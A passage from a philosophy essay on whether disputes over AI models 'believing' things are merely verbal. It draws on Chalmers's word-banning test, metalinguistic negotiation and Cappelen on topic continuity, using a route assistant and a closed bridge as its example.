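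New words may not postpone the argument for long. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) imagines a speaker who talks about models' beliefs. Someone objects that people have beliefs but models are just patterns of activation, so the speaker says "subjective distributions" instead. Someone else objects that "subjective" implies experience. When the speaker switches to "probability distribution", a listener objects that the numbers may not act like real probabilities. Unlike the others, this last objection doesn't depend on what we call the numbers. If a model gives 70 per cent to the bridge being open and 50 per cent to it not being open, its numbers break the rules of probability.

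### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, looks for a way to separate disputes about words from disputes about things. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that it always faces him with the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

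Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To test for this:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that was part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is one, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

People who agreed on what "planet" means would have no reason left to disagree about whether Pluto is one, but they could agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

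A dispute can be verbal in Chalmers's sense even if the word has the same reference for both sides. Suppose both parties in James's story mean by "go round" whatever other English speakers mean by it, and those speakers all mean the same thing. Then the two parties also mean the same thing, and one of them is wrong about whether the man goes round the squirrel. But the argument is still pointless, because they agree about how the man and the squirrel moved. So even if Anna and Victor both defer to ordinary English, and "belief" therefore has the same reference for both, it doesn't follow that they disagree about the model.

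Let us ban "believe", together with "know", "think" and "lie", which would bring the same trouble back.

| What Anna or Victor wanted to say | What they can still ask | Could a disagreement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has taken in that the bridge is closed | Does its activity encode the closure, or only that the notice mentions the bridge? | Yes; they can test the probe on new notices |
| The model won't act on what it has taken in | Will it still send drivers across if a wasted journey costs them an hour? | Yes; they can change the figures and watch |
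| The state is there but too weak | Would strengthening it change the routes? | Yes; they can alter the activity |
| It is the same sort of state as a driver's | Does a mechanism like the driver's produce it and put it to use? | Yes; they need psychology as well |
| The model is conscious of the closure | Does it experience anything? | Yes, but they have no agreed test |
| A stored representation is enough for belief | Nothing further | No |

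Anna and Victor may already agree on the answers to the first five questions. If so, only the last row is left for them to disagree about, and that disagreement disappears if they stop using the word.

Victor might object that the ban hides a real question, namely what belief is. If he is asking what the human samples of belief have in common, he can still ask it in different words, and the fourth row covers part of it. If he is asking something more, he has to say what it is. Chalmers argues that some concepts are so basic that people may be unable to express a disagreement about them in other terms. This is more plausible for "experience" than for "belief", since Anna and Victor each defined belief without much trouble.

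### Arguing about how to use a word

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. Chalmers adds that words sometimes matter, for instance in laws and contracts. Suppose the company's terms of service promise that its assistant "will never tell you anything it believes to be false", and a driver who wasted a morning at the closed bridge asks for her money back. She and the company may agree about everything inside the model and still have to settle whether the assistant believed what it told her.

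The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this sort of argument metalinguistic negotiation. Each side uses a word in a certain way partly to get others to use it that way. A common example is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. The two sides can agree about how fast he ran and still disagree about whether a horse deserves the honour that goes with the word "athlete".

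A negotiation can go well or badly, because some reasons for using a word in a certain way are better than others. The driver can say that people who read the promise expect an assistant that passes on what it has taken in. The company can say that nobody should count as believing something that makes no difference to what they do. Neither reason depends on what "belief" has referred to until now. Miranda Vilchis recommends distinguishing disputes about terms, concepts and things. The dispute over whether the contract covers the stored representation is about a term. Winning it would not settle whether that representation affects the routes, which is a dispute about a thing.

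### Is it still the same topic?

One objection to revising a concept is that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson raised this objection in 1963 against Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one. Strawson compared explication to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. The textbook may be excellent, but it doesn't address what is troubling him.

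Whether the objection succeeds against "quasi-belief" or "belief*" depends on what the person asking wants to know. A man who asks whether his companion robot believes that he is a good person may care a great deal about whether anything in the robot thinks well of him. Telling him that it believes* so would then fail to answer his question. A nurse who asks whether the robot knows where the pills are mainly wants to know which drawer it will go to, so an answer about belief* is enough for her.

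Herman Cappelen thinks people can stay on the same topic even when a word's extension changes. Astronomers before and after 2006 were all talking about planets, although only the earlier ones counted Pluto as one. We can often report that two people said the same thing even if their words didn't apply to exactly the same objects. In the chapter *Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, he finds Chalmers's test helpful but says it gives no account of what makes a topic the same. The test can show that two senses of "belief" differ, but not whether a researcher who moves from one to the other has changed the topic.

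Sarah Sawyer separates the meaning of a word from the concept it expresses. On her view, a word's meaning reflects how people currently characterise a thing, whereas the concept depends on their relation to the thing itself. Revising the meaning can therefore give people a better account of the same topic. This would suit Anna and Victor if all their talk of belief were about one thing. If it is about both a representation and a set of dispositions, Sawyer's distinction doesn't determine which one a revised meaning has to fit.

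Cappelen's test is easier to apply, but it may be too permissive. If people kept asking what robots "believe" after everyone had forgotten the asterisk, their conversations would continue ours without a break. It would be natural to say they were still discussing belief, but they could have stopped asking about something we cared about.

### Changing reference on purpose

Under the causal theory, Chalmers can introduce "quasi-belief" by definition because a new word has no earlier use to compete with. But an existing word like "belief" already has a use that competes with any new definition. Suppose Victor announces at a meeting that "belief" will now refer to any stored representation. On Kitcher's view, it may do so whenever Victor speaks with that intention. But the driver and the manager who missed the meeting still use the word as they learned it.

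A deliberate change can succeed if enough people take it up. Their new uses then become part of the word's history, as the later uses of "Madagascar" did. The International Astronomical Union was able to change what "planet" applied to, fairly quickly, because astronomers followed its ruling and most other people deferred to astronomers. Nobody has such authority over "belief". Cappelen doubts that we control what our words mean, and complains that Chalmers assumes we do. Cappelen's doubt seems right for a word that people use about one another all day. A few researchers can control what it means in their own papers, but not in newspaper reports of those papers.

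People who announce a new sense for a word may not fully control its meaning even in their own use. Suppose Victor says that the model "believes" the bridge is closed, in his announced sense. If he later infers from this that drivers won't make a wasted journey, he has gone back to the ordinary sense without noticing.

### What each choice costs

When we hear that a woman believes a bridge is closed, we expect her to take another road, to say it is closed if a friend asks, and to be surprised if she sees cars crossing it. "Quasi-belief" supports the first two expectations, since they concern behaviour, but not the third if surprise is a feeling. Researchers who adopt the word therefore have to check which familiar inferences still hold. This takes time, but it may stop them from assuming things about a machine that are true only of people.

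Keeping the old word has the opposite risk. Readers told that a model "desires" something may suppose that the model minds not getting it, or that we wrong the model by refusing. If they are told that it "believed" the bridge was closed, they may blame it for lying. Chalmers suggests that "model", "goal" and "probability" carry fewer such associations. But words with fewer associations aren't always clearer, since AI researchers already use "goal" for several different things.

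Grzankowski and colleagues would keep "belief" and state that it has an undemanding sense. This preserves the familiar inferences that depend only on that sense, and it works well for readers who see the statement. But few drivers who read a promise on the company's website will have read the engineers' definitions, so if the company tells them what its assistant "believes", it should also say whether that means what the assistant has stored or what it will act on.
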